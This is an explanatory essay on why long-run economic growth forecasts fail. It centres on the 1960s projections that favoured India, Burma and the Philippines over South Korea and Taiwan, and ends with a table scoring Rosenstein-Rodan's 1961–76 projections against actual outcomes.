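# Why long-run economic growth is hard to forecast: the failed 1960s predictions for Asia and what economists have learned from them

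## Growth rates, income levels and how forecast errors compound

Economic growth is the rise over time in what a country produces. Economists usually measure it by income per head, which is a country's yearly output divided by its population, adjusted for inflation. A long-run growth forecast predicts how fast income per head or total output will grow over ten years or more. Large decisions depend on these forecasts. For example, the US Congressional Budget Office forecasts output growth 75 years ahead to help judge whether the Social Security trust fund will stay solvent, as Müller and Watson noted in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (2016). Around 1960, many economists and development agencies expected the Philippines, Burma and India to lead Asian growth and South Korea and Taiwan to stay poor. Instead, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich while the other three fell behind.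 The economic historian Robert Fogel wrote in *High Performing Asian Economies* (2004) that few American or European economists had anticipated such rapid growth.

### Income per head and how to compare it

Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces within its borders in a year. Older sources often use gross national product (GNP), which adds what residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn inside the country, but for most purposes the difference is small. The difference between total output and output per head is larger. If output grows by 5 per cent and the population by 3, income per head grows by a little under 2, so turning a forecast of total output into one of living standards also requires a population forecast.

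Comparing two countries requires a common currency, but converting at market exchange rates makes rich economies look larger than they are and poor ones smaller, as the World Bank explained in *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024). This is because exchange rates ignore how much less a haircut or a bus ride costs in a poor country than in a rich one. In the World Bank's *ICP 2021* figures, high-income economies produce close to 62 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, but 46 per cent once statisticians allow for prices. Exchange rates also fluctuate for reasons that have little to do with living standards. Heston and Lipsey repeat an example from the economist Irving Kravis, in which Japan's income per head, converted at exchange rates, was 47 per cent above Britain's in 1978 and 5 per cent below it in 1980.

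A purchasing power parity (PPP) avoids both problems. It is the amount of local currency that buys as much as one US dollar buys in the United States. If a basket of goods costs 10 dollars in the United States and 100 pesos in another country, the PPP is 10 pesos to the dollar. If banks there give 25 pesos for a dollar, someone who earns 50,000 pesos a year has an income of 2,000 dollars at the exchange rate and 5,000 dollars at PPP.

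These figures are estimates, and statisticians have revised them heavily. Deaton and Heston (2010), in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts*, report that a new round of price surveys cut the estimate of China's income per head in 2005 from 6,757 dollars to 4,088, and India's from 3,452 to 2,222, with no change in the concept being measured. (At exchange rates the figures were 1,721 and 797.) Some of the difficulty will never go away. A Thai farm labourer lives on rice and an Ethiopian one on teff, a grain that nobody can buy in Thailand, so there is no Thai price to compare with the Ethiopian one.

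Forecasters in the 1960s had little of this data. The economist Colin Clark had published purchasing-power estimates for 53 economies, including the United States, in 1940. But the United Nations Statistical Office and the University of Pennsylvania did not launch the International Comparison Program, the source of the modern figures, until 1968. South Korea and the Philippines first appeared in its results in 1978, according to the programme history in the World Bank's *ICP 2021*.

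These problems affect growth rates less, because each country's own statisticians can compute them in its own currency. *Penn World Table version 11.0* (Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer, 2025), a database covering 185 countries from 1950 to 2023, provides one series that follows national accounts for comparing growth rates, and others adjusted for purchasing power for comparing levels. Misjudging how rich a country already was is therefore a different error from misjudging how fast it would grow.

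### Compounding

Two hypothetical countries each start with an income per head of 1,000 dollars. One grows at 2 per cent a year and the other at 6. After 25 years, the slower country's income per head is 1,641 dollars and the faster one's is 4,292, a difference of a factor of 2.6. Without compounding, they would have reached only 1,500 and 2,500 dollars. Each year's growth adds to the gains of earlier years, so income after *n* years at a rate *g* is the starting income times (1 + *g*)ⁿ. Income doubles in 35 years at 2 per cent and in about 12 years at 6 per cent.

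Forecast errors compound in the same way. Suppose a forecaster expects 2 per cent a year and the country manages 3.

| Years ahead | Forecast income (2%) | Actual income (3%) | Actual above forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,219 | 1,344 | 10% |
| 25 | 1,641 | 2,094 | 28% |
| 50 | 2,692 | 4,384 | 63% |

A growth forecast that is one percentage point too low understates income by only about 1 per cent after a year, but by a large amount after 50 years. The ratio of actual to forecast income is (1 + actual rate) / (1 + forecast rate), raised to the power of the number of years, so the error compounds each year. If a forecaster expected 2 per cent annual growth and the country grew at 6 per cent, actual income after 50 years would be nearly seven times the forecast.

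This is also why a forecast of the growth rate can look respectable while the forecast of income that follows from it is useless.

### What lies behind a growth rate

An economy can produce more because it has more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of those it has. Economists give the name total factor productivity to output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not account for. To find its growth they subtract:

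growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If output grows by 5 per cent, capital by 6 and labour by 1.5, then capital contributes 2 percentage points, labour 1, and productivity the remaining 2. Because economists calculate productivity's contribution as what is left over, it includes new technology and better management but also any errors in counting machines or hours. Forecasters therefore have to guess the future value of something nobody observes directly.

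Convergence is the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster than richer ones, which narrows the gap in incomes. It can be very slow. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) estimates that a typical country's distance from the common growth path takes between 78 and 502 years to halve.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

A conditional projection estimates what growth would be if stated assumptions held. For example, a planner might write that a country would grow at 5 per cent a year if it received 200 million dollars of aid annually, without claiming that the aid will come. A forecast predicts growth without attaching such a condition.

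The same piece of work often contains both forecasts and assumptions. Fogel forecast that growth in Southeast Asia, in which he included China, South Korea and Taiwan, would stay high for at least another generation. Three pages later he asked readers to suppose that these economies grew by 6 or 7 per cent per head each year for that long, so that he could discuss whether technological leadership would then pass to them from the West. It would be fair to hold him to the forecast, but not to mark him down if growth came in at 4 per cent instead of 6, because he had only assumed the higher figure.

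Many of the figures from the 1960s were conditional projections, which makes their accuracy harder to judge. Suppose growth in the planner's example reaches only 2 per cent. The projection may still have been sound if only half the stated aid arrived, but if all of it arrived, the planner was wrong about what aid does. Comparing such projections across countries is riskier still, since each may rest on different assumptions, and a country may rank highest only because its forecaster assumed the most aid.

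A projection's conditions should not excuse its errors, though. An author chooses one set of assumptions from many and presumably thinks it achievable. An agency that lends money based on the resulting number is treating the projection as a forecast, even if the author stated it as conditional.

### Why 25 years ahead is a different problem from next year

Next year's growth depends heavily on events such as harvests and recessions. Over 25 years, good and bad years largely cancel out, so a slump that would ruin a one-year forecast may barely affect the average. According to Müller and colleagues, a longer horizon therefore reduces the uncertainty from short-lived fluctuations but adds uncertainty from slow, lasting changes in the trend, the rate around which yearly growth varies.

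An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose yearly growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 3 percentage points, and the trend itself changes randomly each year with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Suppose also, generously, that the forecaster knows today's trend exactly. Over *h* years, the variation around the trend contributes 3/√*h* points to the uncertainty about average growth, so its contribution shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The drifting trend's contribution grows, and at long horizons it is roughly 0.2 × √(*h*/3) points.

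| Years ahead | From yearly scatter (points) | From the drifting trend (points) | Both together (points) | Income if growth is one standard deviation above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.01 | 3% higher |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 11% higher |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 24% higher |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 59% higher |

Average growth over 25 years is easier to predict here than growth next year, but income in 25 years is much harder to predict than income next year, because any error in the predicted average growth rate compounds. At 50 years, most of the uncertainty about income comes from the growth trend, so predicting business cycles better would improve the forecast very little.

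Real estimates show a similar pattern. Forecasters can express their uncertainty as a forecast interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For the United States, Müller and colleagues give a 67 per cent interval for average growth in income per head of 0.6 to 2.7 per cent a year over the next 50 years, and 0.7 to 2.6 per cent over the next 100. The interval for the growth rate narrows a little because, in their model, trend growth drifts but tends to return slowly towards an average. The interval for the level of income widens considerably. Using the conversion that Müller and Watson spell out, American income per head would be between about 1.35 and 3.8 times its starting level after 50 years, and between 2 and 13 times after 100.

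Even these widths depend partly on judgement. The team had up to 118 years of data on 113 countries, but the data contained almost no information about how far the common trend can move, so their estimate stayed close to their initial assumption. When they assumed the trend could move more, the intervals widened.

### Three ways for a forecast to fail

A forecaster can get the growth rate wrong, put countries in the wrong order, or give a range that is too narrow. These errors can occur separately. Suppose someone predicts that country A will grow at 3 per cent a year and country B at 2.5, but A grows at 2.5 and B at 3. Each forecast is off by only half a percentage point, which would be an excellent result over 25 years, but the ranking is wrong. Someone else predicts 1 per cent for A and 2 for B, and they grow at 5 and 6. The ranking is right, but after 25 years both countries are about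 2.6 times as rich as predicted. A donor choosing between two recipients might prefer the second forecaster, but a finance ministry planning its pensions would prefer the first.

Rankings can also mislead because the fastest-growing country need not become the richest. If country A starts at 1,000 dollars and grows at 6 per cent a year while country B starts at 3,000 dollars and grows at 2 per cent, B is still ahead after 25 years, by 4,922 dollars to 4,292. A overtakes B in the 29th year. Whether a claim that A will "do better" is right depends on whether it refers to growth or income level, and on when it is checked.

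Errors in a forecast range are harder to detect. One outcome outside a 68 per cent interval does not show that the interval was wrong, since about a third of outcomes should fall outside. Testing the intervals requires many forecasts. Lunsford and West (2024) ran such a test on roughly 150 years of data in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They gave each of six statistical models an initial 48 years of history and had it produce 68 per cent intervals for the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They repeated this, moving the starting point forward a year each time, and counted how often the actual average fell inside the interval.

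The simplest model treats each year as an independent draw around a fixed average, so it allows for yearly variation but not for changes in the trend. For a group of variables that included growth in income per head, its intervals typically contained the outcome 50 per cent of the time at 10 years, 42 per cent at 25 and only 27 per cent at 50. A model in which each year's figure depends partly on the previous year's did much better, at 70, 66 and 54 per cent over the same horizons. Another model, which lets the growth rate wander without limit, contained almost every outcome at 50 years, but its intervals were typically 24 times as wide as those of the simplest model, too wide to be useful for planning.

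Lunsford and West judged some of the models reasonably reliable at 10 and 25 years, but none at 50. Their data contain at most two separate 50-year periods per country after the initial 48 years, so there is little evidence for the 50-year judgment. The income series come from 17 countries that are all rich today, so they don't show how well the same methods would have worked for a poor country.

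## The forecasts of 1957 to 1968 and how they were made

Around 1960, economists usually began a growth forecast for a poor country by estimating how much it could invest. They reasoned that poor countries had plenty of workers but too few machines, roads and power stations, so output would rise roughly in step with capital. This let them calculate a growth rate from a saving rate, and several of the best-known forecasts for Asia relied on this method. Other forecasts of the period used no model.

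### From saving to growth

The calculation needs a capital-output ratio, which is the number of units of investment assumed necessary to add one unit of yearly output. Take an economy that produces 1,000 million dollars a year and saves 12 per cent of it. The saving pays for 120 million dollars of new capital. If the capital-output ratio is 3, that capital adds 40 million dollars to yearly output, which is growth of 4 per cent. In general:

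growth of output = saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio

If population grows by 2 per cent a year, income per head then grows by about 2 per cent. (Saving and investment here exclude whatever the country spends on replacing worn-out equipment.)

Economists call this equation the Harrod-Domar model, after Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, but neither man designed it for poor countries. *Beyond capital fundamentalism* (Boianovsky, 2015) traces how development planners came to use it. Harrod and Domar wanted to know why industrial economies fail to grow steadily. In their work, a high saving rate could do harm, because firms might not invest enough to absorb the saving and would leave factories idle. Development planners set this problem aside by assuming that governments would ensure savings became investment, which left a simple link from saving to growth.

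Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, was apparently the first to apply the equation to development planning, in 1952. He wrote it as

growth of income per head = (saving rate × output gained per unit of new capital) − population growth

With a saving rate of 12 per cent and a gain of one third of a unit of output per unit of capital, this again gives 4 − 2 = 2 per cent. In Singer's version, extra people only lower income per person, because an additional worker adds nothing to output without additional capital. Singer allowed that population growth might affect saving or the productivity of capital, but people who applied his formula generally used fixed numbers.

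Planners mostly ran the calculation backwards. A government that wanted income per head to grow by 3 per cent, with population growing by 2, needed output to grow by 5 and so needed investment of 15 per cent of output. If its citizens saved 9 per cent, foreigners would have to supply the other 6. The result was a projection of growth conditional on that investment, rather than a forecast of what would happen. Jan Tinbergen, who chaired a United Nations group of experts on planning, later recalled this method as the usual one at the time.

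The forecasts depended on the capital-output ratio. In 1960, Tinbergen's group put it at around 3 and called it "one of the most useful parameters with a fair degree of stability". The evidence came largely from the United States, where the ratio had stayed steady for decades. But some economists, including Domar, thought it had stayed steady only because new technology offset the falling returns to additional capital. If so, the ratio depends partly on technical progress, and a country that learned new methods quickly would need less capital for each unit of growth.

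The formula was also true by definition. Investment as a share of output, divided by investment per unit of added output, always equals the growth rate because the investment cancels, so the formula holds for every country in every past year, whatever caused the growth. It yields a forecast only if the forecaster knows the ratio of investment to added output in advance. The economist Benjamin Higgins complained in 1959 that Harrod's equations were essentially tautologies, and Harvey Leibenstein and Paul Streeten questioned later in the 1960s whether the ratio determined growth or merely reflected it. They were in the minority, and planners kept using the formula.

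### Rosenstein-Rodan's method

In *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries* (1961), the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan applied this reasoning to nearly every poor country outside the communist bloc and projected each one's output, population and need for foreign capital up to 1976. He had helped to found development economics with a 1943 article on industrialising eastern Europe, and by 1961 he worked at the Center for International Studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The historian Michele Alacevich writes in *The Making of a Development Economist* (2019) that the centre arguably became the Kennedy administration's main source of thinking on development. Rosenstein-Rodan dated his paper January 1961, the month Kennedy took office.

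He wanted to work out how much aid each country should get. His principle was that donors should offer each country capital up to its absorptive capacity, the amount of investment it was judged able to use productively. He thought many countries could raise their investment by 20 to 30 per cent within a few years, but not much faster, because foreign experts could not replace local managers and officials.

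Rosenstein-Rodan proposed three ways to judge absorptive capacity. A forecaster could look at how much a country had increased its investment over the past five years or more, and project a slightly higher rate. The forecaster could also check whether the country had raised its saving, and in particular whether people saved a larger share of additional income than of existing income. The third way was to form an opinion of how well the country organised its administration and development effort. Rosenstein-Rodan denied that this last judgement was arbitrary. He thought "businessmen, economists, or even average tourists" would largely agree on the relative potential of, say, India, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and Indonesia. But he added that the judgement was less certain for more distant years, and that agreement on a ranking assumed "historical continuity".

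He used these judgements to assign each country a growth rate for each five-year period, rather than calculating growth from saving and capital. He then used the capital-output ratio to calculate how much foreign money that growth would require.

That second calculation has four steps. *Y* is a country's yearly output, *r* is its assumed growth rate and *k* is its capital-output ratio. *Y*₀ and *S*₀ are its output and saving in the starting year, and *b* is the share of additional income that its people save.

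1. To grow at rate *r*, the country must add *rY* to its output each year, which takes investment of *krY*.
2. Its own people save *S*₀ + *b*(*Y* − *Y*₀), which is the original amount plus a share of whatever income has since been added.
3. Foreigners must supply the difference between the two.
4. Adding up the differences over five years, with Σ*Y* as the total output of those years, gives the foreign capital required, *F*:

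*F* = (*kr* − *b*)Σ*Y* + 5*Y*₀(*b* − *S*₀/*Y*₀)

For South Korea, for example, Rosenstein-Rodan put output at 2,531 million dollars in 1961 and assumed growth of 3 per cent a year. With a capital-output ratio of 3, the country had to invest 9 per cent of its output every year. It saved 6.5 per cent, and he assumed that it would save 9 per cent of additional income. Each extra dollar of income would therefore require 9 cents of investment and add 9 cents of saving, so the first half of the formula is zero. The gap stays at its 1961 size, 2.5 per cent of that year's output, or 63 million dollars a year. Over five years it totals 316 million, which matches his published figure.

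Small changes in the assumptions change the answer a great deal. Rosenstein-Rodan noted that, for a country growing at 4 per cent, lowering the ratio from 3 to 2.7 would cut the foreign capital required by about 21 per cent. On his figures for South Korea, the same change cuts it by 38 per cent. If he had judged South Korea capable of growing at 4 per cent instead of 3, the formula would have given 146 million dollars a year instead of 63 million. At 7.1 per cent, the target in South Korea's first development plan, it gives about 420 million, so anyone who reasoned this way had grounds to think the plan absurd.

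These were his assumptions for six of the Asian countries from 1961 to 1966:

| Country | Growth of output (% a year) | Saving rate at the start (%) | Share of additional income saved (%) | Foreign capital required (million dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.0 | 8.5 | 23 | 1,678 |
| Burma | 4.0 | 8.0 | 15 | 48 |
| Philippines | 3.5 | 7.5 | 16 | 124 |
| Taiwan | 3.5 | 8.0 | 13 | 29 |
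| South Korea | 3.0 | 6.5 | 9 | 63 |
| Ceylon | 3.0 | 6.5 | 10 | 30 |

Rosenstein-Rodan copied India's growth and saving rates from the Indian government's Third Five Year Plan. The growth rate, which was a target, was the highest in his Asian tables. He said he suspected that the plan's rates were too high, and in brackets he gave an alternative, with growth of 4.5 per cent until 1966 and only 18 per cent of additional income saved.

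He was more confident in his text. India seemed to him to have reached the "take-off" stage, and Pakistan was promising if a little slower. In Burma, saving looked favourable and "the capacity to organize development may follow soon". He counted four Asian countries with prospects of high growth, meaning at least 2 per cent a year per head, though he had named only these three. He also asked which countries had reached sustained growth, meaning growth that leads to further growth instead of stopping after a single improvement. One sign he looked for was the ability to imitate and absorb other countries' methods of production. He judged that India had almost certainly reached sustained growth and Pakistan most probably had, and that the Philippines and perhaps Burma might follow in the 1970s. He thought no other Asian country was likely to do so within ten years, which excluded Taiwan and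 South Korea.

### What he projected for 1976

These are his figures for income per head, in US dollars at the exchange rates he chose. The last column follows from the first two.

| Country | Income per head, 1961 | Projected for 1976 | Implied growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 533 | 780 | 2.6 |
| Singapore | 368 | 445 | 1.3 |
| Colombia | 287 | 387 | 2.0 |
| Philippines | 188 | 238 | 1.6 |
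| Hong Kong | 170 | 253 | 2.7 |
| Ceylon | 123 | 150 | 1.3 |
| Taiwan | 116 | 134 | 1.0 |
| South Korea | 106 | 130 | 1.4 |
| India | 70 | 110 | 3.1 |
| Burma | 61 | 91 | 2.7 |

Economists often retell these projections as a cautionary tale. Easterly (1995) wrote in *Explaining Miracles* that Rosenstein-Rodan had predicted that Sri Lanka would have a higher income per head than Taiwan or South Korea by 1976, and that Argentina and Colombia would leave Hong Kong and Singapore "in the dust". Easterly took this account, some of which needs correcting, from a 1990 work by Hicks.

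Rosenstein-Rodan put Ceylon ahead of Taiwan and South Korea in income per head in 1976 because it was already ahead in 1961. He expected Ceylon's income per head to grow slightly more slowly than South Korea's, and he wrote of the country's rapid population growth and its "relatively low capacity to organize development". Ceylon's lead over Taiwan in 1961 was only about 6 per cent and depended on the exchange rate he used for the Taiwanese dollar. If he had expected Taiwan to grow by 1.8 per cent a year per head instead of 1.0, his forecast would have shown it overtaking Ceylon by 1976.

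The claim about Singapore is wrong, because he put its income per head above Colombia's in both years, by 58 dollars in 1976. In his forecast, Argentina does finish far ahead of both Singapore and Hong Kong, and Colombia finishes ahead of Hong Kong. But the Singapore figure deserves little weight, because he had no separate estimate of its income and gave it the same income per head as Malaya.

Rosenstein-Rodan ranked these ten countries' 1976 incomes in the same order as their 1961 incomes, except that he correctly predicted Hong Kong would overtake the Philippines. At growth rates between 1 and 3 per cent, 15 years is too short for most countries to catch up with another. A critic who looks only at the 1976 incomes is therefore mostly criticising his figures for 1961.

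His serious errors were about growth. He expected income per head to grow three times as fast in India as in Taiwan, and twice as fast in Burma as in South Korea. For the Philippines, he expected only about half India's rate. He thought the country's saving and investment "could and should be raised considerably", and he wondered whether extra aid would reward it for not trying.

Expected population growth explains much of Taiwan's place at the bottom. Rosenstein-Rodan forecast slightly faster growth of output for Taiwan than for South Korea until 1971. But he expected Taiwan's population to grow by 3.1 per cent a year until 1966, which left income per head growing by only 0.4 per cent, below the 0.6 per cent minimum for even his "low-growth" class. Population growth also lowered his forecast for Singapore. As in Singer's formula, more people meant less income per head, and Rosenstein-Rodan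 made no allowance for what a larger workforce might produce.

He called these numbers projections, and each one assumed that the aid would arrive. The growth rates were his estimates of what each country could achieve with all the capital it could use, so for Taiwan and South Korea they were close to upper limits. Because the projections already assumed the aid, a lack of it cannot excuse any that turned out too low.

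### Saving and foreign exchange as separate limits

Rosenstein-Rodan's formula assumes that every dollar saved can buy equipment. This assumption may fail in a country that makes no machinery, because a farmer saves in local currency and a foreign turbine costs dollars. Economists at the United Nations commission for Latin America worked on this problem in the 1950s. A report on Brazil drafted by Celso Furtado pointed out that saving does not always lead to growth in a poor country, because the country also needs the capacity to import. Boianovsky traces the two-gap model to this work. Hollis Chenery gave the model its mathematical form with Michael Bruno in 1962 and Alan Strout in 1966.

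For a target growth rate, the model calculates how far the necessary investment would exceed the country's saving and how far the necessary imports would exceed its export earnings. Suppose a country produces 1,000 million dollars a year and wants to grow by 5 per cent. With a capital-output ratio of 3, it must invest 150 million. It saves 110 million, so its saving gap is 40 million. To carry out the investment and keep its factories supplied, it must import 200 million dollars' worth of goods, but its exports earn only 130 million, so its foreign-exchange gap is 70 million.

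The country needs the larger of the two amounts, 70 million, from abroad. With only 40 million it could cover the planned shortfall in saving but could not buy all the machines, and growth would fall short. The two gaps can differ only in the plan, because in the national accounts drawn up afterwards, investment minus saving always equals imports minus exports. If the full 70 million arrives, people consume more and save less than they could have.

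When a country's exchange gap is the larger one, the model makes aid look more valuable, because each dollar frees savings that would otherwise go unused. It also makes the country's growth forecast depend heavily on exports. A forecaster who expects exports to grow slowly will conclude that the country must either receive a lot of aid or grow slowly too, however much its people save. South Korea exported very little in 1960, so forecasters who used the model and doubted its export prospects had good reason to expect slow growth.

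According to Easterly, Chenery and Strout forecast that India and Pakistan would both grow faster than South Korea between 1962 and 1976. Their account of what might hold a country back was more careful than Rosenstein-Rodan's, but they ranked these countries in the same order. Adding a second limit on growth does not improve a forecast much if the forecaster has to guess both the productivity of capital and the growth of exports.

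### Judgements made without a model

The World Bank's country reports came from economists who had visited the country or studied its accounts. Easterly quotes several of these reports from a 1993 publication in which the Bank reprinted its mistaken forecasts. In 1957 its economists wrote that the Philippines had "achieved a position in the Far East second only to Japan" and had good prospects for sustained long-term growth. In 1958 they wrote that Burma had made "remarkable economic progress" and thought its long-run potential compared well with that of its neighbours.

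They were much more pessimistic about South Korea. Its first development plan, for 1962 to 1966, targeted growth of 7.1 per cent a year. The Bank's first mission to the country had no doubt that this "far exceeds the potential of the Korean economy", and found it "inconceivable" that exports would rise as much as the planners projected. Growth over the period averaged 7.3 per cent a year.

That was a worse mistake than those about the Philippines and Burma. A prediction that a country has good prospects allows for setbacks, and nobody can say exactly what growth rate would refute it. The mission to South Korea rejected outright a specific figure for a five-year period.

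The economist Stephen Enke compared whole regions in a 1963 textbook. He ranked Latin America, the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and what he called Southeast Asia by how favourable their conditions were for development:

| Rank | Income per head | Population pressure | Economic culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | Latin America | Sub-Saharan Africa | Latin America |
| | Middle East | Latin America | Middle East |
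| | Sub-Saharan Africa | Middle East | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| Least favourable | Southeast Asia | Southeast Asia | Southeast Asia |

Low income counted against a region because poor people were thought to save little, so this column applies the saving equation in another form. Enke knew the equation had weaknesses, and he remarked in the same book that some development economists treated its ratios as fixed when nothing guaranteed that they would stay the same.

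Enke's Southeast Asia stretched from the eastern edge of the Middle East to the Pacific. It included India and Burma as well as South Korea and Taiwan, so a donor could not have used his ranking to decide which Asian countries to back, even if Enke had placed the region first. Enke included a column on culture, and other economists also considered it. Easterly quotes one who wrote in 1952 that the region lacked "the economic energy for a vigorous resurgence", and notes that later writers credited East Asia's growth to its Confucian ethic.

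Some thought Africa was more promising. In 1967 the World Bank's chief economist, Andrew Kamarck, thought the continent could have a "bright" economic future by 2000, and that seven of its countries had the potential to grow at 7 per cent a year or more. Income per head fell in all seven between 1970 and 1988. Kamarck had written only of potential, so no outcome could have proved him wrong, but this also made his claim of little use to someone deciding where to lend.

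In 1968 the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal published *Asian Drama*, a long study of poverty in South Asia. Easterly quotes him, again by way of Hicks, as worrying that Singapore's rapid population growth threatened "a mounting unemployment burden". The book mainly covers the countries from Pakistan to the Philippines and leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, although people sometimes count it among the failed forecasts for the East Asian economies. Myrdal's worry about Singapore and Rosenstein-Rodan's low figure for it both came from seeing a rising population chiefly as more people to provide for.

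### Why the favourites looked strong

The countries that forecasters preferred had different advantages. The Philippines had an income per head of 188 dollars on Rosenstein-Rodan's figures, against 116 in Taiwan and 106 in South Korea. School enrolment there was also unusually high for the country's income, partly because of the school system built under American rule. Burma had fertile land and minerals, and before the Second World War it had exported more rice than any other country. India had a large home market, some heavy industry and a detailed plan. Its planners expected people to save 23 per cent of additional income, while Rosenstein-Rodan expected only 9 per cent in South Korea.

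South Korea and Taiwan had few minerals, and their economies had grown slowly for decades. Easterly reports estimates that income per head grew by an average of 0.1 per cent a year in South Korea and 0.4 per cent in Taiwan between 1900 and 1950, compared with 1 per cent in Japan. Schooling did not set them apart either. In 1960 primary enrolment in South Korea was higher than in 58 per cent of the countries in Easterly's comparison, and in Taiwan it was higher than in 63 per cent.

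South Korea had also fought a destructive war on its own soil until 1953, while India and Ceylon had come through the 1940s with little physical damage. But war damage cannot explain the whole ranking, because forecasters were optimistic about the Philippines and Burma, which had both been major battlefields in the Second World War.

Rosenstein-Rodan tried to allow for the quality of government, although later critics said the forecasters had ignored institutions such as property rights and limits on rulers. His third check was an opinion of how well a country ran its affairs. He had no measure of this and relied on what well-informed people already thought. If they shared a mistaken impression of a country, the check could not correct it.

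### A better forecast for Taiwan

Some contemporaries did better. Akira Onishi, in *Aggregate Economic Projections for the Developing Asian Countries* (1964), forecast that Taiwan's output would grow by 6 to 7 per cent a year in the 1960s, about twice the rate that Rosenstein-Rodan had assumed. Onishi worked at the Institute of Asian Economic Affairs in Tokyo and covered ten countries. He set his results beside the growth of the 1950s, each government's plan and Rosenstein-Rodan's assumptions. These are the figures for seven of them, in per cent a year:

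| Country | Actual growth of output, 1950s | Government plan, 1960s | Rosenstein-Rodan, 1961–66 | Onishi, 1960–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6.9 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 6.0–7.0 |
| Thailand | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.3–5.9 |
| South Korea | 4.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 3.8–4.8 |
| Philippines | 4.9 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 4.5–5.2 |
| Malaya | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.9–4.9 |
| India | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Pakistan | 3.3 | 4.8–5.4 | 4.0 | 3.7–4.7 |

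Onishi's model also made output depend on investment. But instead of giving nearly every country a capital-output ratio of 3, he used each country's own record in the 1950s to estimate how much output it got from its investment. This mattered a great deal for Taiwan. Rosenstein-Rodan recorded that Taiwan was investing 18.2 per cent of its output, more than India or South Korea, and he counted two thirds of that as additions to the capital stock. Net investment of about 12 per cent and a ratio of 3 imply growth of 4 per cent. Taiwan had been growing at 6.9 per cent, which implies a ratio of roughly 1.8, so it was getting far more output from its capital than a ratio of 3 would give.

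Something similar happened with Burma, in the other direction. Its official accounts showed gross investment of 21 per cent of output. Rosenstein-Rodan could not believe this, because it would mean Burma needed considerably more capital than other countries for each unit of growth, so he cut the figure to 16 per cent. He may have been right to distrust the accounts, but he did so partly because they did not fit his ratio of capital to growth. A forecaster who corrects the data in this way will have trouble noticing that some countries use capital well while others waste it.

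Onishi's forecast for South Korea was less accurate. He placed it among the countries whose growth would hold steady or slow down, and judged its 7.1 per cent target out of reach. His treatment of exports may partly explain the error. He estimated how much the rich countries would import as their economies grew, then divided those imports among exporters according to the pattern of world trade in 1960 and 1961. This method did little to distinguish countries that were about to win new markets.

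Onishi returned to the question a year later with a model that linked 14 Asian economies to one another and to Japan. *Projections of Economic Growth and Intra-Regional Trade for the Developing ECAFE Region* (1965) named Taiwan, Hong Kong and Thailand as the economies sure to grow by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s. He expected the Philippines, Pakistan and Malaysia to join them in the 1970s, and he left out South Korea. He assumed that exports to countries outside the region would keep growing at their 1955 to 1962 trend, so the model still could not predict an export boom that had not yet begun.

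A forecast that simply extended each country's growth rate from the 1950s would also have put Taiwan first and India near the bottom. It would have ranked South Korea and the Philippines equally, since both had grown by 4.9 per cent a year, though part of South Korea's growth was recovery from the Korean War.

South Korea's own planners came closest to its growth rate, but it would have been hard to know in advance to trust them, because other governments' plans were just as ambitious. Ceylon's called for growth of about 6 per cent a year, and Burma's for 5.9 per cent, rising to 7.6 per cent after 1965. Onishi dismissed all three plans as out of reach and was wrong only about South Korea's.

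## What happened to the forecast countries after 1960

Critics of the 1960s forecasts usually quote the worst ones. Rosenstein-Rodan covered most of Asia, so his good projections can be scored along with his bad ones. As a set, they were less accurate than a forecast of the same growth rate for every country would have been, and his ranking of the countries by growth was closer to the reverse of the actual ranking than to the actual ranking.

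### Scoring the 1961 projections

The outcomes below come from the *KILM-GGDC Data set for Developing countries*, which gives annual GDP per head from 1950 to 2000 in 1990 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. It covers 12 of the economies that Rosenstein-Rodan projected, counting Pakistan and Bangladesh as one because they were a single country until 1971. It omits some others in his table, such as Nepal, Laos and South Vietnam.

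Taiwan is an example of how the forecasts are scored. Its income per head rose from 1,558 dollars in 1961 to 4,600 in 1976, so yearly growth was (4,600 ÷ 1,558)^(1/15) − 1, or 7.5 per cent. Rosenstein-Rodan forecast a rise from 115.9 dollars to 133.7, or 1.0 per cent a year, which was 6.5 percentage points too low. He converted incomes to dollars at exchange rates, while the outcome figures use purchasing power parity, but this matters little when comparing growth rates.

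| Economy | Projected growth per head, 1961–76 (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) | Actual minus projected (points) | Projected rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.4 | 7.8 | +6.4 | 7 | 1 |
| Taiwan | 1.0 | 7.5 | +6.5 | 11 | 2 |
| Singapore | 1.3 | 7.1 | +5.8 | 9 | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 2.7 | 6.1 | +3.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Thailand | 1.2 | 4.4 | +3.2 | 10 | 5 |
| Malaya | 1.4 | 4.1 | +2.7 | 6 | 6 |
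| Ceylon | 1.3 | 3.2 | +1.9 | 8 | 7 |
| Indonesia | 0.9 | 2.7 | +1.8 | 12 | 8 |
| Philippines | 1.6 | 2.4 | +0.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Pakistan | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 4 | 10 |
| Burma | 2.7 | 1.3 | −1.4 | 2 | 11 |
| India | 3.1 | 1.1 | −2.0 | 1 | 12 |

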